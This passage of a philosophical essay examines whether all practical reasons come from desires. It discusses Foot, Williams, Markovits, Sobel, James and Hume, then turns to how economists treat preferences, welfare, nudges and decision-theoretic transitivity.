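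The comparison with etiquette shows that a rule can apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to follow it. But value-based theorists can meet Foot's challenge by appealing to the wife's misery rather than to a rule. Her misery seems to count against what her husband does, whereas nothing comparable depends on how someone words a reply. They can also agree that he is neither inconsistent nor irrational, because someone can fail to respond to a reason without being either. Foot is right that calling his conduct immoral doesn't prove that he has a reason to stop, but he may still have one.

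Foot's critics also worry that morality would collapse if it depended on what people happen to care about. She replies that Kant was wrong to think that people who do not act out of respect for the moral law are always seeking their own pleasure or happiness. Someone who simply wants other people to do well can be truly charitable, and someone who loves truth and liberty can be just. The citizens of Leningrad did not panic during the siege at the thought that only their shared devotion to the city stood between them and the Germans. Foot suggests that moral people might likewise see themselves as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice". This is a good answer to the fear that decent people would give up morality, but it gives the husband no reason to be moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she later revised her view about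 whether moral judgements necessarily supply reasons.

### What we can still say about the husband

Williams thought we could say almost everything we want to about such a man. Ventham (2023), in *Morality without Categoricity*, quotes his list of criticisms, which includes "ungrateful, inconsiderate, hard, sexist, nasty, selfish, brutal". Williams refused to say only that the man has a reason to be nicer, which believers in external reasons want to add.

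Blaming the husband seems to imply that he had a reason to act differently. Benjamin Kiesewetter, whom Ventham also quotes, thinks it incoherent to criticise someone while accepting that he had sufficient reason for what he did. Williams agreed that blame implies reasons but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that blaming someone can create the reason it implies. If the husband wants other people's respect, their blame gives him a new reason to be kinder.

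This account has two weaknesses. It makes blame inappropriate if the husband is too hardened to care about anyone's respect, though he then seems to deserve blame even more. And where blame does work, it gives him a reason that concerns his reputation rather than his wife. The encyclopedia entry mentions a better option for subjectivists, based on work by Nomy Arpaly, which is to deny that blame implies reasons. Perhaps people deserve blame when their bad acts come from a character that lacks certain concerns. This would explain why we blame the husband but not a falling tree, and we would blame him for his indifference rather than excuse him because of it.

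Ventham argues that subjectivists can be moral realists. On her view, moral standards are objective. Like a country's laws, they exist whatever any individual wants, but they give reasons only to people with moral desires. Such desires are hard to escape. For example, Bren wants to help others and knows she should go to a protest, but it is raining and the cat is asleep on her lap. Her wish to help doesn't disappear just because helping is inconvenient, so she finds the decision difficult. If Marlene doesn't care about the cause and stays at home to reorganise her bookshelf, we can call her selfish but not irrational. Ventham adds that we criticise many things that have no reason to be otherwise, such as a boring painting or a noisy bird.

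Ventham explains why morality gives some creatures no reasons by pointing to babies and most animals, who have no moral obligations and no moral desires. Children begin to have moral reasons as they begin to care about not hurting people. But young children may have no obligations because they don't understand what they are doing, whereas the husband does understand. The comparison with law raises a similar doubt, because a country's laws don't normally exempt residents who dislike them. Ventham shows that objective moral standards can be combined with desire-based reasons, but she does so by giving up the second claim, as Foot did. Whether her view should be called "moral realism" depends on whether we think morality must give everyone reasons.

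### Markovits's argument from valuing one's own ends

Some Kantians hope to keep the first two claims while starting from what each person values. Their argument would have to work even for Caligula. On Street's view, he could have every reason to torture people for fun if his values were coherent. He is a harder case than the husband, who merely doesn't care whether his wife suffers. Frankfurt, who denies that morality has any independent authority over what we care about, could agree with Street.

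Julia Markovits argues in *Moral Reason* (2014) that immorality always involves a kind of incoherence. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, sets out her argument in four steps:

1. Whatever a person values after procedurally rational deliberation gives her reasons.
2. She must be able to explain why her valuing something has this power.
3. The explanation can't be that each person's values give reasons only to that person.
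4. The only coherent explanation is that she is valuable herself, and that what valuable beings rationally value is worth pursuing. Other people are valuable in the same way, so what they rationally value gives her reasons too.

Markovits supports the second step by considering someone who has no explanation. She thinks she has reason to eat pomegranates if she values eating them, and reason to play Parcheesi if she values playing it, but she sees no connection between the two. Markovits finds such a list arbitrary, and thinks procedural rationality requires people's ends to support one another systematically. Sobel replies that "incoherent" can mean either "inconsistent" or "not well ordered". A list of unconnected reasons may be untidy without containing a contradiction.

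Sobel's main objection is to the third step. Subjectivists do have a systematic explanation that applies to everyone, which is that a person's rational values give that person reasons. Markovits says that a stranger must be able to see how a consideration gives someone a reason, and a stranger can easily see that Ronnie has a reason to dance because he likes dancing. She also suspects that we can't recognise a reason that only one person has, such as a mother's reason to benefit her own child, unless we see some value for everyone in people's acting in this way. But Sobel observes that she offers this only as a suspicion, and an argument that every immoral person is incoherent needs stronger support.

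Markovits also warns against arrogance. If a stamp collector thought that only the things *he* valued were worth anything, he would be dismissing everyone else's judgement without justification. Sobel agrees, but subjectivists don't claim this. They think the stamp collector's values give him reasons in exactly the same way that other people's values give them reasons.

Caligula could say the same. He could accept that his victims have excellent reasons to escape, and that they are as important from their own points of view as he is from his, but it would not follow that he has any reason to let them go. Markovits might then ask why anyone's valuing should give reasons at all if people have no value in themselves. Sobel answers that subjectivists also think people matter in a way that rocks don't, because a person can create reasons by starting to care about something. If Markovits means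 that people have a value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, her conclusion may be true, but her argument would then start from a premise that a subjectivist need not accept.

### Why moral reasons seem to bind everyone

Sobel accepts that people like Caligula are possible and that they may have no reason to be moral. He tries to explain why this is so hard to believe. Everyone seems to have a significant reason not to steal a homeless person's gloves and shoes on a freezing night, whatever they care about. Sobel thinks very common desires, together with some mistaken beliefs, could produce this impression even if it is false.

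Most people do not want to harm innocent strangers and would much rather get what they want in some other way, so nearly everyone has some reason not to take the gloves. People who behave badly also risk prison, and they may lose friends and the benefits of cooperation. They have to worry about being caught, unlike the wearer of the ring of Gyges in Plato's story, whom the ring makes invisible.

Many people also believe that God may reward good behaviour after death. As in Pascal's wager, even a small chance of a better eternity would be a powerful reason to be good. Sobel says that most polls put the share of Americans who see a decent chance of this at over 95 per cent, but he names no poll. Surveys of belief in God would not measure this, since someone can believe in God without expecting a reward. The explanation would still work if the figure were much lower, as long as the belief is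 common enough to influence how people think about morality. Popular stories encourage a similar belief by making villains suffer in the end.

"Ought" has more than one sense. Subjectivists can agree that Caligula morally ought to stop, while denying that he ought to in the sense of having most reason to. People who don't separate these senses may think that subjectivists deny something obvious.

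These points explain why we would expect almost anyone we meet to have a reason to be decent. They explain less well what we take that reason to be. The risk of prison and the hope of heaven give the thief self-interested reasons to leave the gloves, but most people would say he should leave them because their owner will freeze without them. Widely shared concern for others fits that thought better, since a person who has it wants to spare the owner for the owner's sake.

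We could test Sobel's explanation by asking people who are confident that there is no afterlife whether someone who cannot be caught and has no sympathy for anyone has a reason to leave the gloves. If they understood the case and said no, that would support Sobel. If they were as sure as everyone else that this person has a reason, Sobel would have to rely on the two senses of "ought" or on habits of thought that survive when people set the relevant beliefs aside.

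### If anybody's caring is enough

The cruel husband doesn't care how he treats his wife, but she does. If things matter when *anybody* cares about them, her wish for him to stop may give him a reason. James thought it would, since he held that every claim creates an obligation.

James wrote that "any desire is imperative to the extent of its amount". He concluded that, since we can't satisfy every demand, the best act is the one that leaves the least dissatisfaction overall. He thought societies had gradually learned this by experiment, giving up slavery and judicial torture as people began to hear the complaints of those who suffered from them.

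James's argument has a gap when applied to the husband. James allows that nothing would require a common standard in a world of two thinkers who ignored each other's preferences, and a subjectivist could describe the husband and wife in this way. James rejects this picture because philosophers want to bring everyone's ideals into a single system, but the husband may have no such wish. A subjectivist can also say that a demand gives a reason to the person who makes it, and that others need a further reason to help.

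Ralph Barton Perry, who had been James's student, turned the wider idea into a definition of value. In *General Theory of Value* (1926), he held that a thing has value when anyone takes any interest in it. An end to the wife's suffering is therefore valuable because she wants it. To show that her husband has a reason, we need one more premise:

1. The wife wants her suffering to stop.
2. Whatever anyone wants has some value.
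3. Everyone has some reason to bring about what has value.
4. So the husband has some reason to stop hurting her.

Perry's definition supports the second premise but not the third. According to the third, each of us has reasons to relieve other people's suffering that don't depend on our own cares. If we limited this premise to people who care about others' interests, it would again not apply to the husband. The wide reading therefore gives him a reason only if we reject the claim that all his reasons depend on his own desires. James saw that such an obligation might fail to move anyone. He wrote that if our hearts don't respond to a claim, no appeal to an eternal moral order will make up for it.

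This position is coherent and keeps the idea that nothing would matter in a world without minds. Like the value-based view, it implies that the husband has a reason he doesn't care about. The two views differ more clearly over Caligula. His wish to see people suffer is also a demand, so James's principle implies that everyone has some obligation to satisfy it, though his victims' demands would normally outweigh it. If a stadium full of people shared Caligula's wish, their combined demands might outweigh those of a single victim.

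James imagined a bargain that raises the same difficulty. Millions would live in perfect happiness on condition that one lost soul endured lonely torture. He thought we would immediately feel that accepting the bargain would be hideous. But if obligations vary with the amount of desire, our revulsion is only one more demand to weigh against those of the millions. Value-based theorists can say instead that a wish to see someone tortured gives nobody a reason to grant it, however many people share that wish.

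## Why moral philosophers often take subjectivism for granted

The examples of Caligula and the cruel husband make subjectivism hard to believe. Yet many philosophers treat it as the default view, which we may assume until someone argues us out of it. Parfit wrote in 2001 that most people who had a theory of reasons accepted a desire-based one. In *Yes, the Theory Is Abstemious, But* (2017), Reitsma says that analytic philosophers often regard subjectivism as the default, and cites Robert Nozick, Donald Hubin and Elijah Millgram.

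### Hume, Russell and a survey

Subjectivists usually trace their view to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions." He also wrote that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason, which is the remark Frankfurt discusses.

Scholars disagree about whether Hume had a theory of reasons at all. He thought that reason discovers what is true or false. A preference is neither, so it can't conflict with reason or agree with it. He added that it would not be contrary to reason for him to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. Reitsma suggests a subjectivist reading of this remark, on which a person has reason to look after himself only if that serves something he wants. Millgram and Jean Hampton think Hume had no theory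 of practical reason, not even one on which people ought to take the means to their ends. If they are right, Hume did not hold the view that subjectivists cite him for.

Bertrand Russell was more explicit in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), where he defined reason as choosing the right means to an end one wants to achieve, and said that it has nothing to do with choosing ends. But this defines a capacity, and someone who accepts the definition can still ask whether any facts count in favour of having one end rather than another, even if we recognise those facts through some other capacity.

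PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, give some idea of how many hold such views today. Of the 888 who answered a question about practical reason, 38.7 per cent accepted or leaned towards an Aristotelian view, 30.6 per cent a Humean one and 18.9 per cent a Kantian one. Some chose more than one answer. Another 249 skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough.

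The Humean view therefore has many supporters but no majority. We also can't be sure what they support, because the question did not define its labels. Reitsma mentions a common division of the field into Humean subjectivism, Kantian constructivism and Aristotelian realism, and respondents who had this in mind probably took "Humean" to mean subjectivist. Others may have been thinking of the Humean theory of motivation, which a value-based theorist can accept. On the survey's question about well-being, 18.6 per cent favoured the satisfaction of desires, while 53.2 per cent favoured an objective list of goods.

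The question about practical reason was new in 2020, so we can't tell from the answers whether the Humean view has become less popular since Parfit wrote. We also can't tell what philosophers assume when they write about something else. A view that fewer than a third of them hold could still be the default if the rest feel that the burden of proof is on them.

### From explaining to justifying

Subjectivism can seem obvious if we confuse reasons that explain actions with reasons that justify them. Suppose a woman is running along a station platform because she wants to catch the train. Her desire explains why she is running, so we may say that it is her reason. We can then easily conclude that all reasons, including those that justify actions, come from desires. Williams avoided this mistake by arguing for a link between the two kinds of reason, but many people who assume subjectivism offer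 no such argument.

Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a more careful argument. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so someone who believes that a shop is open should change her mind when she finds it shut. Intentions work the other way round, since we try to make the world fit them. If she intends to go shopping on Wednesday, the fact that she hasn't gone yet is no reason to drop the intention. An intention is more like an architect's blueprint than a sketch of a finished building. If reason only helps us find out how the world is, it seems unable to produce intentions or give us grounds to criticize them. The same seems true of desires, since we try to make the world fit them too.

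This difference between desires and beliefs does not show that there are no reasons for or against our basic desires. Fear isn't simply a belief either, yet Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that it is irrational to fear something one knows to be harmless. Hume could criticise a passion that rests on a false belief, but a man terrified of a spider he knows to be harmless may have no false belief about it. A subjectivist might reply that danger sets a standard for fear, and that nothing sets a similar standard for desire. That may be true, but value-based theorists deny it, and it doesn't follow from this difference between desires and beliefs.

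### Desires and the scientific picture

Naturalists want an account of reasons that fits with science. Psychologists can study desires, but no scientist has detected a value independent of everyone's attitudes. So it may seem that if there are any reasons, they must come from desires.

Yet the facts that value-based theorists cite are often just as natural as facts about desires. In Parfit's example, we have reason to prefer a drug because it is safe and effective. A doctor can find out whether a drug is safe as easily as whether her patient wants it. The fact that the drug's safety, or the patient's desire, *counts in favour* of taking it is harder to fit into a scientific picture.

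Subjectivists therefore have to explain what counting in favour is, just as their rivals do. In *How to be a Subjectivist*, Sobel agrees with Parfit and Scanlon that a naturalist must do this to finish her work, as Schroeder tries to. But Sobel points out that Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* and Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* also have a good claim to be compatible with naturalism, and neither is subjectivist. To choose between a theory like theirs and Schroeder's, we would still have to compare what they imply about particular cases. Sobel says he has found no compelling argument from naturalism to subjectivism, though he doesn't claim that nobody could find one.

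Many philosophers also seem to see no conflict between naturalism and moral facts. Naturalist realism was the most popular view about the nature of morality in the PhilPapers survey, at 31.6 per cent. Some of these philosophers may be subjectivists about reasons, but they evidently don't think a scientific outlook forces them to give up moral truth.

A stricter naturalist might say that there are no normative facts. Wallace and Kiesewetter discuss expressivism, the view that normative judgements express desires or plans rather than state facts. They object that reasons for belief are arguably as normative as reasons for action. A geologist who says that her readings are a reason to expect an eruption is also making a normative claim. If naturalism rules out all normative facts, it rules out the fact that anyone has reason to believe a scientific theory, including the theories that inspired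 naturalism. Expressivists can try to extend their account to reasons for belief, as Street extends her Darwinian argument, but they then lose the contrast between respectable science and suspect values. Denying that there are facts about reasons also would not support the claim that desires determine those facts.

### Letting people choose

Subjectivism can also seem more respectful of people than its rivals. Suppose Marta, who is seventy, wants to sell her house and sail round the world. Her son tells her that she has good reason to stay at home, regardless of what she wants. He sounds as if he is trying to run her life. Someone who dislikes his attitude may be drawn to the view that Marta's reasons depend only on what she cares about.

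But whether Marta has a reason to stay is a different question from whether her son may stop her from leaving. He can think the voyage foolish and still believe the decision is hers, as people often do about their friends' marriages. Subjectivism does not protect her from interference either. On many versions, her reasons depend on what she would want if she knew what months at sea were like, so a son who thought he knew this better than she did could use the theory as an excuse to hide her passport.

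Respect for choice is awkward for subjectivists in another way. Most people who value it think that the son has a reason to let Marta decide even if he cares nothing for her freedom. That reason would not come from his desires, so a subjectivist can't guarantee that he has it, even if she cares about freedom herself and hopes that he does too. Value-based theorists can say that he has this reason whatever he desires. Joseph Raz, for example, defended personal autonomy at length in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought that there are many good but incompatible ways to live, so what is valuable often leaves people free to choose.

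A better argument for subjectivism is that it explains why reasons should matter to the person who has them. Reitsma reports Hubin's point that nobody can "shrug off" reasons that come from her own basic desires, because she can't say that they belong to someone else's point of view. If Marta longs to see the Pacific, she hardly needs anyone to explain why that should matter to her. This is an attraction of the theory, but it doesn't apply to every desire. The father in Frankfurt's example can shrug off his sudden desire to shoot his son. And Parfit would say that Agatha isn't entitled to shrug off her future agony just because she is indifferent to it.

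### When the two theories agree

Parfit asked how so many people could be mistaken if no reasons come from desires. He answered that desire-based and value-based theories usually agree about which desires we have reason to fulfil. Most of what people want is worth having to some extent, so value-based theorists agree that people usually have some reason to get what they want. Desires also affect other facts that matter, since getting what one wants may be pleasant and going without may be distressing or distracting. Suppose a man wants so badly to know the result of a match that he can't concentrate on his work. On Parfit's view, he has a reason to look it up because that would end the distraction, not because he wants to know.

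Parfit also thought that desire-based theories seem to cover most of the truth if we consider only reasons for acting. He described someone who wants medical treatment to restore his health, wants to be healthy so that he can finish a great work of art, and wants to finish it so that he will be famous after his death. A subjectivist can easily explain why he should get treatment. The deeper disagreement appears only when we ask whether he has any reason to want posthumous fame. Philosophers who are discussing which treatment he should choose may never ask that question.

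This is a plausible account of how people could come to accept a false theory, but subjectivists can give a similar account of their opponents. Sobel thinks that everyone seems to have reason to be decent partly because nearly everyone has desires that decency serves. Like Parfit, he relies on the fact that what people want and what seems worth wanting usually coincide. If this coincidence weakens the evidence for subjectivism, it also weakens the evidence for the value-based view. The cases that matter are those in which the theories disagree, such as Agatha's agony or the wall that nobody will see. They may also disagree about more ordinary choices, such as which of two jobs a woman has more reason to take when she longs for the less worthwhile one.

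### Taking the means to one's ends

Subjectivism may seem safe because it appears to require only that people take the means to their ends, and hardly anyone disputes that requirement. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick treated means-end rationality as the default because every theory of rationality includes it, though this doesn't show that rationality involves nothing more.

Reitsma explains that subjectivists also need a means-end principle, which passes reasons on from a person's basic desires to whatever would satisfy them. He illustrates the principle with Desiree, a student who badly wants a good mark, knows she must study to get one and has no competing desire, but doesn't open her book. Reitsma says she is irrational by subjectivist standards, and that subjectivists can easily explain why this should matter to her, since she is neglecting something she wants.

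James Dreier has argued that a desire to follow the means-end principle could not give the principle its force. If Desiree also wanted to take the means to her ends, studying would help to satisfy that desire too, but this would give her a reason to study only if the principle already applied to her. Reitsma, citing Dreier, accepts that the principle applies to people whatever they want. Subjectivists thus need at least one norm that does not come from desire.

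Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that if a person's ends are simply whatever she pursues, nobody could ever fail to pursue her ends. Desiree's end would then be to sit still. If her end is instead the good mark, although she is doing nothing to get it, then something must give the mark a claim on her that sitting still lacks. Korsgaard concluded that the means-end principle needs a further principle that gives our ends authority.

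A subjectivist can answer part of this by pointing out that people can want things without pursuing them. Desiree would be delighted by a good mark and dreads a bad one. But her feelings show only that she wants a good mark, and Korsgaard asks why wanting it should have authority over what she does.

Some philosophers reject moral requirements because they can't see how anything could have authority over people regardless of what they want. In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Hampton argued that the means-end principle has the same kind of authority. So either this authority is too mysterious for a scientific picture of the world, and we must reject the means-end principle too, or it isn't, and this objection to moral requirements fails.

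Hubin, who calls his position neo-Humean, replied in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001). He accepts that nothing further grounds the authority of means-end reasoning, and he does not regard this as a defect. This is a fair defence of subjectivism, but value-based theorists can use it too, since they also treat some claims as basic. Hubin's reply therefore puts the two theories on an equal footing, which is not enough to justify treating subjectivism as the default.

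Sobel thinks there is less to explain, because a reason to achieve an end already includes reasons to take the means. If Desiree has a reason to get a good mark, part of having that reason is having a reason to study. Value-based theorists need the same idea. A passer-by who has a reason to save a man's life has a reason to call an ambulance, and it would be odd to ask for a separate principle connecting the two. This largely removes Hampton's difficulty about means, but it doesn't show that reasons for *ends* come from desires.

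Means-end reasoning can also seem to support subjectivism because people confuse having a reason with being coherent. If a man intends to poison his neighbour and believes that he must buy arsenic to do it, but doesn't intend to buy any, nearly everyone would agree that his attitudes don't fit together. Wallace and Kiesewetter mention a conception of practical reason that is concerned only with this kind of coherence. The man could become coherent by buying arsenic or by giving up his plan, so his incoherence doesn't show that he has any reason to buy it. Subjectivists who think that every desire gives a reason say that he has one, because he wants his neighbour dead, but many people would dispute that.

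### Who owes an argument

Reitsma describes subjectivism as a modest theory, since it appeals only to a person's desires and the means-end principle. Perhaps it deserves to be the default for that reason, but a theory that posits few sources of reasons can still make a very strong claim. Subjectivism would be false if Agatha's agony gave her even one reason that didn't come from her own favouring attitudes. Parfit's claim that *no* reasons come from desires is equally strong. It is more modest to say that some do, as Chang and Behrends believe.

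Philosophers have not justified treating subjectivism as the default view. They can reasonably assume that someone with reason to pursue an end usually has reason to take the means to it, but this leaves open where reasons for ends come from. Sobel, himself a subjectivist, thinks subjectivists must first find cases that their theory explains better than its rivals do, because otherwise nobody would have any reason to accept it, and must then answer the apparent counterexamples. A philosopher who starts from the premise that all reasons come from desires should either argue for it in this way or warn readers that her conclusions depend on it.

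## Why economists and psychologists take ends as given

Economists and psychologists seldom ask whether the things people want are worth wanting. Most of them leave this question aside because they can answer their own questions without judging ends, and someone can do that while believing that some ends are much better than others. Their practice therefore doesn't show that ends can't be criticised, and it isn't good evidence for subjectivism.

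### Noble ends and base ones

Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature & Significance of Economic Science*, defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means that could serve different ends. Critics had complained that economists were preoccupied with a low kind of conduct. Robbins replied that economists study what limits people in achieving their ends, not the ends themselves, which "may be noble or they may be base." An abbot who can afford either a new roof or food for the poor faces an economic problem, and so does a casino owner who can afford either more tables or a bar.

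Scarantino writes in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that many economists still accept Robbins's picture of economics as a science free of value judgements. That picture concerns what economists should study, so Robbins could consistently have thought the abbot's ends better than the casino owner's, just as a map-maker can show the roads to a hospital and a prison without thinking them equally good places to be.

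In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could do without claims about people's minds. Suppose a shopper buys fish and wine for £20 when meat and beer would have cost £18. In Samuelson's later terms, she has "revealed" a preference for the fish and wine. If prices change and she buys meat and beer when she could still afford the fish and wine, her choices are inconsistent. Economists can check this from prices and her purchases, without asking what she enjoys, let alone what she ought to enjoy.

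In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("There Is No Disputing about Tastes", 1977), Stigler and Becker describe the usual reading of the maxim, on which tastes are "the unchallengeable axioms of a man's behavior". On this view, we may criticise a man for satisfying his desires inefficiently, but we can't argue him out of them. We may have to stop an arsonist by force, since persuasion won't change his taste for fires. Though it resembles subjectivism, this view is about what persuasion can achieve. Even if no argument would move the arsonist, it doesn't follow that he has no reason to stop.

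Stigler and Becker prefer a different reading, on which tastes are stable and much the same in everyone, so arguing about them is as pointless as arguing about the Rocky Mountains. They want economists to explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices, incomes and experience. They might say that Ronnie has learned to get more out of dancing than Bradley has, though both have the same underlying tastes. This strategy for explaining behaviour doesn't imply that anyone's tastes are beyond criticism.

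### Three claims about preferences

Economists use preferences for more than one purpose, and it is easy to run together three claims:

- Preferences explain what people choose.
- Preferences determine how well off people are.
- Preferences give people reasons.

Economists need something like the claim about choice to predict behaviour, and many rely on the claim about welfare to judge policies. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) describes tastes as indispensable for both purposes. Only the claim about reasons is part of subjectivism, and accepting it is not enough to make someone a subjectivist, because subjectivists also hold that reasons have no other ultimate source. Chang, for example, accepts that some desires give reasons but is not a subjectivist.

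The claim about choice does not imply the claim about reasons. An economist who wants to know how far a tax will reduce smoking has to study smokers' preferences, but she need not think that any of them has a reason to smoke. Preferences are even less closely tied to reasons if they are defined by choices. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) takes from economics textbooks the definition that a person prefers A to B if she would choose A when she could have either. By this definition, Quinn's man who turns on radios prefers them to be on, though nothing about having them on appeals to him. A preference in this sense need not be a favouring attitude. Heathwood pointed out that the claims about welfare and reasons are also independent.

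The philosopher Daniel Hausman helps to explain why people confuse the claims. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), he thinks economists use the same theory to predict choices and to set out the conditions that preferences must meet to justify choices. Someone who begins by explaining a purchase can therefore end up justifying it without noticing the change. But Hausman regards preferences as "more like judgments than feelings". On his account, Jill prefers one job to another if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks relevant. Her preference may then rest on reasons, such as the good the job would do, rather than being their source.

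### Getting what one wants and being better off

Broome observes that welfare economists, who assess how policies affect people's lives, start by saying that someone prefers a thing and then, almost without noticing, say that she is better off with it. He partly blames the word "utility", which economists use both for a person's good and for a numerical representation of her preferences.

The claim that people are better off with whatever they prefer is false if taken literally. Broome brushes his teeth thoroughly because he thinks doing so is good for them, but his dentist has hinted that it wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers the option that is worse for him. The usual response is to appeal to the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Many subjectivists make the same appeal in their accounts of reasons.

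Broome thinks economists are really attracted to the theory by liberalism. They tend to believe that people should run their own lives and that governments should do what voters choose. He argues that these ideals tell us what should happen, not what is good, and illustrates the difference with a valley that is about to flood. If the government builds defences, every farmer will pay a tax and live in modest comfort. If it doesn't, the river will ruin the farmers on one side, and those on the other will grow rich because they have fewer competitors. Nobody knows which side will flood, but suppose each farmer is optimistic and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be the other side. They may then all prefer to have no defences.

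Yet leaving the valley undefended can't be better for all of them. If the river will probably flood one side, leaving it undefended is worse for the farmers on that side and better for those on the other. If the chances are equal, the risk of ruin makes it worse for everyone. Broome is inclined to say that the government should still respect the farmers' unanimous wish, although the result will be worse.

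The example depends on the farmers' disagreement about probabilities, and Broome calls this objection to the preference theory arcane. But it shows that one can defer to people's preferences without believing that they make anything good. An economist who wants governments to give people what they choose need not accept any theory of welfare, let alone a theory of reasons.

### Correcting people's preferences

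The economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism based on preferences, but he wanted to count only some of them. Fumagalli (2025) quotes two of his restrictions in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. The first counts only the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The second excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

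The restrictions have different justifications. A subjectivist could accept the restriction about facts, since correcting people's mistakes doesn't involve telling them what to want. But a sadist may be fully informed, and Harsanyi excludes his preference because of what it is for. This rules out the wishes of a stadium full of people who, like Caligula, want to see someone tortured, but it requires a moral judgement about ends. Some philosophers object that watching the torture might still benefit the sadist. They can agree that a government should ignore his wish, but their reason would be that the wish is wicked, not that satisfying it would do nothing for him.

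Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the idea of correcting people's mistakes in *Nudge* (2008). They recommend policies that steer people towards certain options without removing any others, and say that these policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In their best-known example, customers in a cafeteria tend to choose whatever food is most prominent, so the director influences them however she arranges the food. Thaler and Sunstein want her to help customers choose as they would if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

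Infante and colleagues argue that people often have no such hidden preferences to discover. They cite an experiment, published in 1990, in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, yet the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it which valuation is mistaken.

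A field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen raises the same problem. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Their hunger that day didn't indicate how hungry they would be a week later. But this doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar was the better choice.

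Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that he has unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But perhaps nothing he knows or cares about settles how to weigh one against the other. If so, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without error. Infante and colleagues conclude that Thaler and Sunstein are assuming an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.

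This is a strong objection to the idea that every inconsistency hides a true preference. It is weaker where people's aims are clear. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than she needs to for exactly the same electricity is probably making a mistake. The objection is also a bigger problem for the cafeteria director, who needs a ranking of cake and fruit, than for subjectivists, who can say that Joe has enough reason to choose either.

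Defenders of corrected preferences have tried to do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above*, which describes preference satisfaction as still the dominant standard of welfare in economics, appeals to structural rationality, meaning that a person's attitudes fit together. An economist could then look for a coherent set of preferences that suits Joe without supposing that some part of him already reasons perfectly. But if two coherent sets suit him equally well, one ranking cake first and the other fruit, she still can't tell the director what to do.

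Fumagalli thinks preferences can determine welfare without being fully informed or fully consistent, as long as they rest on accurate information and careful judgement. How much information a person needs may depend on the choice she faces. His standard is more realistic than asking what SuperReasoner would want. Critics object that nobody can say which information and how much consistency are enough without making value judgements. Subjectivists who idealise face a similar objection.

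In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) give up the claim that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. People sometimes prefer what is worse for them, either because they have false beliefs or because they care about something other than themselves. Hausman and McPherson hold instead that preferences are often good evidence of what will benefit people, because people tend to know their own circumstances and look after their own interests. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) adds that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are poor evidence of benefit.

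This lets economists go on using most of their methods, and it seems to be the best defence of those methods. But to find out when preferences are reliable evidence, economists need at least a rough idea of what makes people better off, so they can no longer stay entirely neutral. The view doesn't support subjectivism. Parfit could accept it, since he thought that most of what people want is worth having to some extent. Hausman's position is different from Thaler and Sunstein's. After Hausman replied to criticisms from Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, they acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

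### Maurice stays at home

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, comes closer to the claim about reasons because its users often treat it as a guide to what people should do. According to the traditional idea behind it, which Morris and Ripstein describe in *Practical Reason and Preference*, people act rationally if they act effectively to achieve their ends, given what they believe. The theory doesn't prescribe ends, but it requires preferences to be consistent. In particular, they must be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

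A common argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose a man prefers mountaineering to staying at home, Rome to mountaineering, and home to Rome. He has planned a weekend at home, and a travel agent offers to change his plans for £1 each time. He pays to go mountaineering, pays again to switch to Rome, and pays a third time to stay at home, so he ends up with his original plan and has lost £3.

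In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome gave these preferences to a man called Maurice, who can explain them. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather go to Rome than climb mountains, because mountaineering frightens him. But given a choice between climbing and staying at home, he would climb, because he thinks staying would be cowardly. He thinks choosing Rome over the mountains is cultured rather than cowardly.

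Maurice doesn't seem irrational. As Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains, the usual solution is to describe his options in more detail. Staying at home is really two options, depending on what he turns down, and Maurice ranks the four possibilities like this:

1. staying at home without being a coward
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
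4. staying at home as a coward

Maurice's preferences are no longer circular. The travel agent's trick also fails, because staying home after turning down the mountains is different from what he had at the start.

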